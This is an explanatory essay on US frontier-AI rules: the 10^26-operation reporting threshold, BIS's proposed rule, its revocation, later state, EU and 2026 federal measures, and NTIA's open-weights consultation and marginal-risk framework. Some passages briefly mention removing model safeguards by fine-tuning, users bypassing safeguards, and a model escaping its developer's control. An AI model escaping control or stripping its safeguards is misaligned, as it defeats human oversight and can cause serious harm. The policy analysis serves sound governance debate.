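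A small company might also never need to train a model with 10^26 operations, because it could use better algorithms and adapt open-weight models. But competition would probably push some small developers to train at that scale once they could afford it.

### Ways to keep small developers out

The simplest remedy would have been to raise the threshold on a schedule. To keep the price of a reportable run at its 2023 level, Commerce would have had to raise the threshold about 1.5-fold a year, to 3.4 × 10^26 by late 2026 and 10^27 by mid-2029. The late-2026 threshold would still have covered Grok 3 and Grok 4. But someone has to check that prices are falling at the expected rate, and raising the threshold while algorithms improve lets more capable models escape reporting. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recommends periodic reviews and a designated body with enough information and expertise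 to update the rules. It also suggests stating a law's purpose in the text, so that whoever updates the threshold knows what it is for.

Kumar and Manning considered a threshold tied to the largest training run so far. For example, a regulator could require reports every three months on any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest existing one. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, a steady enough number for a regulator to plan its staffing. Small developers would stay well below the threshold as long as the largest training runs kept growing.

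However, a relative threshold can be stricter than a fixed one. A tenth of the largest known run, Grok 4, would be 5 × 10^25, half the number in Biden's order. That threshold would have covered GPT-4.5 even on Epoch AI's low estimate, though not Llama 3.1 405B. The regulator would also need reliable figures for the largest runs, which companies tend to keep secret. Kumar and Manning add that the choice depends on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being ahead of everyone else. A model that could help someone build a weapon, for example, would still be dangerous after a competitor trained a bigger one.

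A rule could instead keep the 10^26 threshold and add a cost test, so that developers had to report only runs that also cost at least, say, $100 million. This would protect small companies while it lasted, because falling prices could not bring them under the rule. But the cost test would soon replace the compute threshold in practice. At the middle rate in the table, the price of a $126 million run would fall below $100 million in about seven months, and from then on a developer could exceed 10^26 without reporting. Regulators would also have to decide whether the cost included failed experiments, salaries and chips the company already owned.

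A revenue test is easier to check, since companies already keep accounts, and it would directly exempt universities, volunteers and most startups. It would also exempt a new laboratory that had raised billions of dollars but had not yet sold anything.

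## Whether the government would tighten the rule

Falling prices could bring small developers under the rule even if officials left it unchanged. The critics also expected officials to tighten it, either by lowering the threshold or by demanding more from the companies above it. Andrew Ng wrote, in the same post as his remark about pocket watches, that governments' reporting requirements tend to become more burdensome over time.

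### The ratchet argument

Nabeel Qureshi, who writes about technology, granted that regulations usually start out reasonable, but he worried that they work like a ratchet and can tighten but not loosen. He gave the example of institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on people at American universities and hospitals. They began as a response to abuses in medical research, but many now also review surveys and interviews that are unlikely to hurt anyone.

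Maxwell Tabarrok was more sarcastic, remarking that no law that only required reports had ever grown into an enormous waste of time. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 is one that did. It requires federal agencies to describe a project's environmental effects before approving it. It does not forbid any project, but the statements can run to hundreds of pages and take years to write.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected agencies to gradually turn voluntary AI guidelines into a "back-door regulatory regime" without a vote. He thought the lack of AI laws from Congress would make this easier. For instance, an agency might publish advice on testing models, then require its contractors to follow it, and eventually treat it as the standard that every careful company should meet.

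A reader replying to Zvi Mowshowitz suggested that the order's definitions mattered more than its requirements. A new fire rule for restaurants is easy to write when the law already defines a restaurant and officials keep a list of them. Biden's order made model weights, training operations and large computing clusters part of the government's vocabulary, so whoever drafted the next rule could add a duty for them in a sentence.

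The programmer Jeff Garzik compared the order to the export controls of the early 1990s, which let American companies sell only weak encryption abroad. The example fits the critics' argument poorly, because the government relaxed those controls in 2000. It also raised its limit on exports of fast computers almost a thousandfold in ten years. In both cases, exporters could count the sales they were losing, so they had good reason to lobby. Nobody has much reason to lobby against a report that takes a large company a few hundred hours, so the reporting rule might well last longer and grow.

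Mowshowitz accepted most of this. He thought such arguments were usually valid, and called this one the correct reason to worry about the order. He named environmental review and research ethics boards as rules that had done great harm. But he complained that the critics raised the same objection to every proposal, which made it useless for telling good rules from bad ones, and that their only alternative was to do nothing indefinitely.

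He also thought the government might lower the threshold as methods improved, and he expected it eventually to need costly safety requirements or outright prohibitions. The two sides therefore made fairly similar forecasts, but they disagreed about whether future models would be dangerous enough to justify stricter rules.

### The survey and the proposed rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent its first mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. It went to companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models, according to the notice of the permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). The replies were confidential by law. BIS thought that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold, so companies must have reported mainly on their plans.

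BIS proposed the permanent rule on 11 September 2024 and gave the public until 11 October to comment. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. It expected the number of covered developers to grow, but suggested that future updates to the technical conditions might limit the growth. Only a higher threshold would have that effect, so BIS was apparently considering raising it. It left models trained on biological data, which had a threshold of 10^23, to a separate survey.

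The draft settled several questions that the order had left open. It required a report for "any AI model training run" above the threshold, so a company could not avoid reporting by arguing that its model was harmless. BIS counted fine-tuning as training but applied the threshold to each run, not to the total compute used to train a model. Someone who briefly fine-tuned a published model would therefore not have had to report, even if the original developer had used more than 10^26 operations. This removed one of the open-source movement's more serious worries. However, BIS did not specify whether a developer that trained a model in several stages had to add up the compute used in each.

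For computing clusters, BIS raised the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and specified that the limit of 10^20 operations per second excluded sparsity. Excluding sparsity ruled out the strictest reading, under which 25,000 chips would have reached the limit by the earlier figures for Nvidia's H100. But BIS still did not specify the numerical precision, and it dropped the condition that the machines had to be in a single datacentre.

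Other changes were stricter. The order had applied its model-reporting duty to "companies", which gave universities and volunteer groups some basis to argue that they were exempt. BIS proposed to cover every American citizen, permanent resident and organisation, as well as anyone located in the United States. Its definition of a company included academic institutions, research centres and any other organised group of people, so a volunteer collective that trained a model of this size would have had to report it.

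The timetable was also more demanding than the order's requirement to report "on an ongoing basis". A developer would have to email BIS every quarter about any training run above the threshold planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to a request for clarification. A developer that stopped training at that scale would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop writing to BIS.

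The questions had to cover the order's three topics, which were training, test results and the protection of model weights. BIS added a fourth topic for other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security, and said the questions "may not be limited to" these topics. BIS could therefore have asked for more each quarter without proposing another rule. The best evidence for Ng's prediction from the life of the order is that officials expanded the reporting duty in less than a year, although they kept the compute threshold the same.

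The cost would still have been small for the companies concerned. BIS estimated that the survey would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each. At an assumed $200 an hour, each company would pay about $67,000, or 0.05% of the $126 million estimated earlier for one run of 10^26 operations. If a single company did all 5,000 hours, it would pay $1 million, which is less than 1% of the cost of the run.

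BIS certified that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses, defined for this purpose as those with at most $47 million in annual revenue. It described all the companies above the thresholds as well-resourced. The draft did not exempt open-weight models or impose any special duty on them.

### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

Suhail Doshi, who had offered $100,000 for a lawsuit against any agency that carried out the order, argued that an executive order was not law. That is true, but a president can use an order to direct an agency to exercise a power Congress has already granted. Brian Chau asked lawyers whether the president had any authority to make companies comply, which depended on the Defense Production Act.

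Section 705 of the Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he considers it necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. It specifically allows studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The Act defines national defence to include homeland security and space as well as military production. BIS had already used this power to survey other industries about their production, finances and supply chains.

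In the Federal Register, BIS therefore had to justify a rule about AI safety as a study of the defence industry. It pointed out that manufacturers already used AI in aircraft, missile launchers, signals intelligence and cybersecurity software, and argued that dual-use foundation models could improve all of them. It said the government needed to know how many companies could build such models, whether to encourage more, whether the models were reliable and whether an enemy could disable them. BIS also wanted to see the results of tests for dangerous abilities, because an enemy might use similar models to develop weapons.

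A company challenging the rule could have argued that a chatbot sold to the public is not part of the defence industry, and that quarterly questions with no end date are not a study. The Supreme Court had ruled in June 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so BIS would have had to persuade a court that its reading was the best one. But Congress had given the president wide discretion to collect information, and BIS had at least a plausible military reason for every question.

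Doshi would have had trouble using his money to challenge the rule in court. American courts hear cases from people whom a rule injures, and his image-generation company was far below the threshold. Mowshowitz wondered how anyone would bring the case. The large developers could have sued, but they had little reason to fight the government over a few hundred hours of work. No reported lawsuit had tested the rule by the time Trump revoked the order.

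The choice of statute also limited how far BIS could tighten the rule. Section 705 lets the government collect information, but not forbid a company to train a model or publish its weights. BIS would have needed a different law to impose a licence requirement, and it used one for that purpose in January 2025.

### The revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (The White House, 2025), which revoked 78 orders and memoranda. In its statement of purpose, he criticised Biden's policies on diversity, immigration and climate but did not mention AI. The order also required White House officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind or replace it where appropriate.

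Some accounts credit the revocation to an order on AI that Trump signed three days later, numbered 14179 according to an endnote in the administration's AI Action Plan, as reproduced by Chiang. The President's letter to the Speaker of the House, sent by the White House on 17 March 2025, confirms that the revoking order was Executive Order 14148. The letter also says that the national emergency over malicious cyber activity, on which Biden had based his rule for cloud providers, remained in effect.

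BIS had not made its proposed rule final. The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months, and officials never lowered the threshold in that time. This does not show that the ratchet argument was wrong, because any president can undo an executive order in a day, while review boards and environmental statements rest on statutes and regulations, which are much harder to remove. The treatment of the threshold in other rules is a fairer test.

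### The number in later rules

On 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office, BIS published an export rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to most of the world, and it used the same threshold as the executive order's reporting rule, 10^26 operations. Critics had predicted that the government would move from requiring reports at that threshold to requiring licences, and it did so in little more than a year.

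But BIS exempted open-weight models, which the critics had most wanted to protect. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so more closed models would have become exempt as open models improved. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before most companies were due to start complying.

State legislators also borrowed the threshold. California's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model took on its developer's duties only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Opponents of Biden's order had also called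 compute a weak measure of danger, but they used that point to argue against regulating models at all.

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, and New York's RAISE Act kept 10^26 but replaced the cost test with a revenue test. The European Union chose a threshold a tenth as high.

| Rule | Training compute | Money test | Main duties | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
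| Biden's order, October 2023 | 10^26 | none | report on training, security of weights and test results | revoked January 2025 |
| BIS proposal, September 2024 | 10^26 | none | quarterly notices and answers to BIS's questions | never final |
| Export rule, January 2025 | 10^26, closed weights only | none | obtain a licence to export weights | withdrawn |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | training cost above $100 million | safety plan, ability to shut the model down, yearly audits, incident reports | vetoed September 2024 |
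| California SB 53 | 10^26 | revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | in effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | revenue above $500 million | publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | takes effect January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | none | notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | in effect since August 2025 |
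| Trump's order, June 2026 | none; classified test of cyber abilities | none | none compulsory | in effect |

None of the American rules in the table set a general compute threshold below 10^26, and Biden's order had included the lower threshold for biological models from the start. As algorithms improved, developers could train more capable models while staying under the unchanged general threshold. Mowshowitz had been more willing to see it lowered than any American government was.

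EU negotiators agreed on the European threshold in December 2023, only weeks after Biden signed his order, and it was not a reduced version of the American one. A model above the European threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole European market, but the developer can try to rebut that presumption. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

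The difference between the two thresholds matters a lot for open-weight developers. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half of Biden's threshold but almost four times the European one. Z.ai's GLM-5, at about 6.8 × 10^24 operations, was below both. The EU exempts open-source developers from some paperwork unless their models pose systemic risk. A run of 10^25 operations would have cost roughly $13 million at 2023 prices, so the EU rule could reach companies much smaller than Meta.

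### More duties for fewer companies

The duties did grow after Biden's order, which let a company describe its safety measures to the government in confidence, however poor they were. Tam writes in *United States*, an overview of American requirements for frontier AI developers, that California now requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Illinois will require independent audits every year from 2028. Connecticut adopted narrower rules on internal reporting and whistleblowers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists California, New York and Illinois as states that have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

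SB 53 fits Thierer's prediction quite well, because several large developers had written safety frameworks voluntarily before California made them compulsory. But legislators made that change in public, after a governor had vetoed a stricter bill, whereas Thierer had expected agencies to do it quietly because legislators had failed to act.

The revenue tests also address part of Ng's complaint about small companies. A startup that trains a model above 10^26 operations in California has to publish some information about the model and report critical incidents, but it needs the full safety framework only once its revenue passes $500 million. When falling prices let such companies train at that scale, the heaviest duties will still apply only to their largest competitors. Biden's rule, which used a compute threshold alone, would have applied the same duties to all of them.

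These tests do not exempt a wealthy company that publishes weights. Meta's revenue is above all of the limits, so the state laws would cover it once it trained a large enough model, and none of them exempts a developer for releasing its weights. But a company can publish a framework without keeping its weights private. The duties that would have been hard to reconcile with open release were both in SB 1047, which did not become law. They were a shutdown requirement, which the bill's sponsors limited to copies under the developer's control, and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

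### A voluntary order with a classified threshold

The Trump administration returned to the subject in 2026 because of AI's potential effect on computer security. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview identified thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Officials discussed reviewing such models before release, and an early, unsigned draft of an order would reportedly have made the review mandatory. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some compared the plan to a Food and Drug Administration for AI. In May, Trump postponed a signing ceremony a few hours before it was due to start, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

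On 2 June he signed a revised version, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409. It directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, and may help it choose those partners. The earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days.

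Section 3(c) rules out reading these provisions as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. It mentions the "publication, release, or distribution" of models, so the disclaimer covers open weights too. A company can decline to take part without breaking any rule. On paper, this regime is lighter than Biden's, which required companies to report.

Many observers doubted that Trump's 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity would stay voluntary in practice. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, refers to "mandatory implications" in its subtitle but stresses that the order's disclaimer supports a voluntary approach. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that the administration seemed to want much the same result as compulsory approval, and notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners.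 Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that officials might use such powers against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware noted that the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology.

Some of the people who had argued over the threshold in 2023 took less familiar positions on the new order. Neil Chilson, who had mocked the drafting of Biden's order, approved of Trump's rejection of licensing but wanted a deadline for the government to decide whether a model was covered. Samuel Hammond, who had supported the 2023 threshold, welcomed the new order but would have preferred a civilian agency to run the tests. Mowshowitz considered the new order effectively a licensing system. He thought it was better than nothing but regretted that the country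 had passed up more careful rules, including the parts of Biden's order on the largest models.

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected most strongly to the secrecy. Most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so researchers might not know whether the model they were training was covered. He guessed that officials had classified the process to hide their failure to agree on a better threshold than 10^26 operations.

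That was only a guess, but the secrecy does show one advantage of the old compute threshold. A developer could work out its training compute before buying any chips, and anyone could argue in public about whether 10^26 was too high or too low. Under the new system, a developer has to ask the government, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials have tightened the threshold. The new test of hacking ability does measure danger more directly than compute, which critics had complained did not measure it.

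The administration did not publish the framework after finishing it, either. An official confirmed on 3 August that it was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that it was still secret. Thierer had warned in 2023 that voluntary guidance could become regulation out of public view. This process best fits his warning, although the administration responsible for it had revoked the order he was criticising.

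### Proposals in Congress

Congress had still not passed a law of its own. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a 25 June bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, one of which would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits. None had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

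Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft builds on a framework limited to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. The spending test would cover a well-funded new laboratory that has no product to sell yet, which the state laws miss. Covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and let registered outside evaluators review them.

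The draft would also let the government stop a model, which neither Biden's order nor SB 53 allowed. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. These conditions are demanding, but a court order would be a far heavier intervention than a request for information. An order would also come too late for open weights that a company had already published, which might tempt the government to act before release.

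Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier developers, but warns that divided government makes the outcome uncertain. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) also expect a push for AI legislation but do not know what form it will take. They think the states may move faster.

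## How the consultation on open weights was framed, and who answered

Section 4.6 of Biden's order, the only part written specifically for open weights, called for advice and put no duty on developers. Opponents of the order still had reason to follow it, because the advice could recommend restricting publication.

### What section 4.6 ordered

Section 4.6 gave the Secretary of Commerce, Gina Raimondo, 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to ask companies, academics and civil society groups about models with widely available weights, and then send Biden a report on the models' benefits and risks, with recommendations for policy and regulation. She had to work through NTIA and consult the Secretary of State.

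The executive order stated that publishing model weights could bring substantial benefits to innovation but also substantial security risks, such as the removal of a model's safeguards. It called for the consultation to cover the risk of people fine-tuning models or removing safeguards, and the benefits to research, including AI safety research. It also called for input on voluntary, regulatory and international ways to manage the risks while keeping the benefits. The order did not propose a limit on publishing weights, but NTIA was free to recommend one.

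Section 4.6 covered "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined by size and dangerous abilities, not compute, so its scope did not depend on the reporting threshold. The largest Llama 2, for example, was big enough to qualify although it fell far short of the threshold. Whether it met the rest of the definition depended on how well someone could make it perform at dangerous tasks. The consultation could therefore lead to rules for models that nobody had to report, and raising the threshold would not have prevented that.

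### Before the request

NTIA had opened an inquiry into AI accountability in April 2023, partly to find out how to make AI systems more transparent. It drew about 1,500 responses. The R Street Institute, where Adam Thierer works, found it ironic that the same agency was now asking whether open systems might be too transparent. But the two inquiries are compatible, because publishing a model's weights gives people the model itself, not just information about it such as test results.

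Researchers at Stanford and Princeton had meanwhile been working on how to compare the risks, and had held workshops on open models. In December 2023 some of them published a policy brief, which NTIA later cited. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, the brief mainly advised policymakers to look at marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond that of closed models or existing technology.

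### What NTIA asked

NTIA published its request for comment in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February 2024, with a deadline of 27 March. It had nine numbered questions, or more than 50 including subdivisions, by the count of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The introduction was fairly favourable to open models, with three paragraphs on their benefits and one on their risks. NTIA thought open models could help small businesses, scientists and people resisting authoritarian governments. The risks it listed included fake intimate images, mass disinformation and the falling amount of compute needed for fine-tuning.

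NTIA first asked what "open" and "widely available" should mean. It asked whether it should presume that weights were widely available if they went to more than a set number of entities, such as 10,000 or 1 million. A low number could cover a release that the developer meant to restrict. Meta, for example, would have reached 10,000 by approving a tenth of the requests it received for the first Llama. NTIA also recognised many stages between fully closed and fully open.

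The Abundance Institute (2024) criticised this part of the consultation. It thought NTIA was trying to divide a spectrum into categories so that officials could rate the risk of each differently, and it called the underlying concepts amorphous. But any rule about publication needs a dividing line, because a developer has to know whether the rule applies before it shares a file.

NTIA also asked how long open models take to match closed ones, which affects how much a ban on publication could achieve. If another developer will publish an equally capable model within a year, a ban would delay public access by up to a year, leaving time to repair software or prepare other defences, but if the gap is ten years, it could keep a dangerous ability out of most people's hands for much longer.

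Question 2 asked how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models and of other software and information, which is the marginal-risk comparison, though the question did not use that term. Other questions dealt with competition, including in industries such as health care, marketing and education. Open weights matter to small companies because training a model is expensive. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, put the cost of the 3.3 million chip-hours used to train the Llama 2 models at about $6 million. A startup that adapts one of these models avoids that expense but still has to buy or rent chips from the same few suppliers.

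Several of NTIA's questions gave critics grounds for suspicion because they showed that officials were considering restrictions, though none was a proposal. NTIA asked what measures could reliably prevent weights from becoming widely available, and whether anyone could regain control of weights already published. It asked whether particular people should be denied access, and whether sites such as Hugging Face should host models that fail safety standards. It also asked what part the government should play in "supporting or restricting" the availability of weights.

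NTIA, part of the Commerce Department, returned to the reporting threshold in Question 8(b), less than four months after Biden signed the order. It noted that the Secretary of Commerce could change the threshold, and asked whether a cutoff such as 10^26 operations was a useful way to reduce risk in the long term, particularly the risk from open weights. In the next question, it asked for more durable measures.

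### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor and colleagues' paper is dated 27 February, the day after the request appeared. It sets out six steps for assessing a particular misuse of open models, adapted from methods in computer security. Its 25 authors included employees of Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub, EleutherAI and the Center for Democracy and Technology, all of which later took part in the consultation. They wrote in a personal capacity, but when a company's comment recommended the framework, one of the company's own employees had often helped write the paper.

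One of the paper's two worked cases is the use of AI to find flaws in software automatically:

1. The first step is to identify the threat, including who might carry it out and with what resources. Here the attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or governments looking for flaws they can exploit.
2. The second is to describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long used fuzzing tools, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks, and free kits such as Metasploit. They need only one flaw that works, while a defender has to worry about all of them.
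3. The third is to describe existing defences. Companies protect their systems in layers, search for flaws with the same tools, and pay outsiders who report them.
4. The fourth is to look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The researchers knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used one for this purpose. A closed model's developer can watch how people use it, but may not be able to tell an attacker from a security engineer, since both ask it to find flaws.
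5. The fifth is to ask how easily society could defend itself against any added risk. Defenders can use language models too, for example to make fuzzing cover more of a program, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. The last is to state the assumptions. In this case defenders have to keep getting good tools and spending money on them, and better models must not greatly shift the balance towards attackers.

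Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk from the models of early 2024 was low. After Claude Mythos Preview identified thousands of previously unknown flaws in 2026, anyone assessing an open model of similar ability would have to repeat at least the last three steps. The sixth step shows which assumption to check first.

In the other worked case, fake sexual images of real people, the researchers instead found a considerable marginal risk. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but an open image model can be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and then even an unskilled user can produce them. Users can easily get around the safeguards, and many of the models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can withdraw them. The researchers thought the authorities should act against specially adapted models and the distribution of the images.

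A model small enough to run on a phone would have been far below the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and below the tens of billions of parameters in the order's definition. The clearest evidence of harm from open weights therefore concerned models that fell outside the reporting rule and, strictly speaking, the consultation, although NTIA did invite comments on models outside the definition.

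When Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found that only one, on child sexual abuse material, was complete. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. They acknowledged that their framework cannot weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and does not account for dangers nobody has thought of. They left out scenarios in which AI takes control from humans, although the order's definition included the evasion of human control.

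Deciding what to compare a new open model with is also difficult. If officials compare it with the open models already available, each release may add only a little risk while the total keeps growing. Comparing it with closed models or with web search partly avoids this problem, but the answer may then depend on which of the two they choose. An open model may be much more useful to an attacker than a search engine but hardly more useful than a closed model with weak safeguards.

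### The letter of 25 March

Two days before the deadline, 23 organisations and 24 academics sent Raimondo a joint letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). It was drafted by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for civil liberties online, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The signatories had little in common with the investors and startup heads who wrote to Biden in November 2023. They included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the National Fair Housing Alliance, Creative Commons and the R Street Institute. They began the letter by praising the administration's work on AI. At least one signatory also had ties to industry. Joelle Pineau signed as an academic at McGill University, but Kapoor and colleagues' paper, published a month earlier, lists her under Meta.

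The signatories agreed that open models bring benefits that policy should protect, such as cheaper research and independent checks for discrimination. They also agreed that policy should depend on clear evidence of marginal risk, and that where such a risk exists, the government should choose a narrow remedy, such as enforcing civil rights law, before it considers broad limits on weights. They accepted that openness can make some risks worse.

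The signatories also asked Raimondo to develop "better proxies for risk" than training compute alone, though they would still have let officials use compute alongside other measures. Their footnote cites Rishi Bommasani, who had written in November 2023 that nobody had shown that compute predicts the results of risk tests, let alone a model's effect on society.

The critics worried more about export controls than about the consultation itself. In October 2023, *The Atlantic* reported that the Commerce Department was considering restrictions on a broad category of general-purpose AI programs. In December, Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told an audience at Georgetown University that officials were discussing large language models and that he had a team working on an answer. Anyone abroad can download a file posted on the internet,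 so a licence requirement for exporting weights could have prevented American developers from publishing them at all.

The signatories wanted a public comment period before any such controls, and they wanted agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science to have a say alongside the national security agencies. They argued that broad controls might violate the First Amendment, because American courts had treated the source code of encryption software as protected speech in the 1990s and in 2000. The signatories were right that controls were coming, but the export rule of January 2025 exempted open weights.

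### The comments

NTIA received 362 comments, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. The initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, summarised 31 comments from other organisations, which did not include OpenAI or Anthropic. Nearly all 31 favoured open models, but the initiative advocates openness and chose comments it found compelling, so they are poor evidence of the balance among all 362.

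The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), which studies catastrophic risks from AI, took the most cautious position. It thought developers should release weights only when they can be confident that doing so will not cause harm. It believed existing systems were probably not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but it wanted to set a precedent for later ones.

The comment from Stanford HAI (2024), signed by 21 scholars from several institutions, called for substantial evidence before the government imposed substantial requirements on developers. It applied the six steps and found too little evidence for NTIA to make a decisive recommendation. The scholars recommended more research funding and suggested that officials consider requiring developers to disclose information to the government and the public.

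The two comments differed little on the facts as of early 2024. Neither claimed that anyone had shown existing open models to be catastrophically dangerous. They disagreed about what to do while the evidence was missing. The Stanford approach risks delaying action until someone has demonstrated the harm, when the weights may already be on thousands of computers. MIRI's approach risks blocking useful models indefinitely, because a developer can rarely prove that a general-purpose system is harmless. Nobody can recall published weights, so MIRI's position is stronger when the possible harm is very large. The Stanford position is stronger for lesser harms such as fraud or spam.

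The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) submitted 40 pages of its own, with the fullest discussion of the evidence. It cited an exercise by RAND, a research organisation, in which teams playing terrorists planned a biological attack. Some teams had a language model and the others had only the internet, but the two groups' plans did not differ in viability by a statistically significant amount. OpenAI ran a similar test with GPT-4 and found mild improvements on two of five measures, too small to be significant. These results concern the models of the time, and the center acknowledged that a future open model might pose a material risk. It wanted the government to get better at detecting such a risk.

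In the table below, the rows for Meta, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Andreessen Horowitz, Google and The Future Society follow the Open Source Initiative's summaries.

| Commenter | Position on open weights | How it would judge risk or set rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford HAI | distinct benefits; too little evidence for a decisive recommendation | marginal risk; no position on compute thresholds |
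| Center for Democracy & Technology | against broad restrictions; no material marginal risk shown so far | better tests and narrow rules; doubted counts of operations |
| Abundance Institute | saw openness as a spectrum | considered the concepts behind NTIA's categories amorphous |
| Meta | broad availability of American open models serves the national interest | common scientific standards for risk assessments and tests |
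| Hugging Face | good for competition, innovation and understanding of AI | standards of best practice; safety by design in development and use |
| EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group | restrictions are costly and bring little benefit | users examine a model and its training data for their own purpose |
| Andreessen Horowitz | wary of general claims that open models are riskier | opposed treating them differently from closed models |
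| Google | lower barriers for developers worldwide | rigorous assessment of both benefits and risks |
| The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance | feared that overly strict rules would concentrate the market | risk categories and thresholds tied to the results of tests |
| MIRI | release only with confidence that it will not cause harm | a model's capabilities |

The Future Society shared the critics' fear of concentration but still wanted thresholds. It proposed basing them on how a model performed in tests, and a model that did badly enough could be classed as an unacceptable risk. The Partnership on AI, which had signed the joint letter, also thought that every foundation model needed some safeguards, in proportion to its risk. At the other end of the range, the software company Databricks wanted the government to allow open weights even for the most capable models and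 to place duties on the companies that deploy them.

Andreessen Horowitz repeated its warning about AI companies that seek protection from competition. It may have had Google and Microsoft in mind, but their comments do not fit that description well. Google praised open models for helping organisations of all sizes to compete. Microsoft asked the government to cultivate a healthy open-source ecosystem, although it left room for adjustments to deal with particular risks. The large companies did not use this consultation to ask for a ban on open weights. But a company may say something different in a private meeting, so the public comments do not disprove the charge of regulatory capture.

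Respondents to the consultation commonly framed their answers in terms of marginal risk. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, wanted reliable ways to measure it, and New America's Open Technology Institute (2024) listed studying it as its first recommendation. The institute also called for common requirements for responsible development "across the entire gradient of openness". Such requirements would also put duties on closed developers, which many of the order's opponents had wanted to avoid.

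NTIA's question about 10^26 received much less attention in the comments that the Open Source Initiative summarised, and none of the summaries mentions compute thresholds. The Stanford scholars did not answer the question either, though seven of them had signed the joint letter requesting better proxies.

The Center for Democracy & Technology addressed the compute threshold as part of a legal argument. It warned that courts might treat model weights as protected speech, although it admitted that precedents about source code might not apply, since people can read source code but not weights. If courts did protect weights, any rule would need to fit a demonstrated problem closely. The center listed the number of operations used in training as a feature that does "not clearly correlate to specific risks", and thought judges would be sceptical of broad rules that relied on it.

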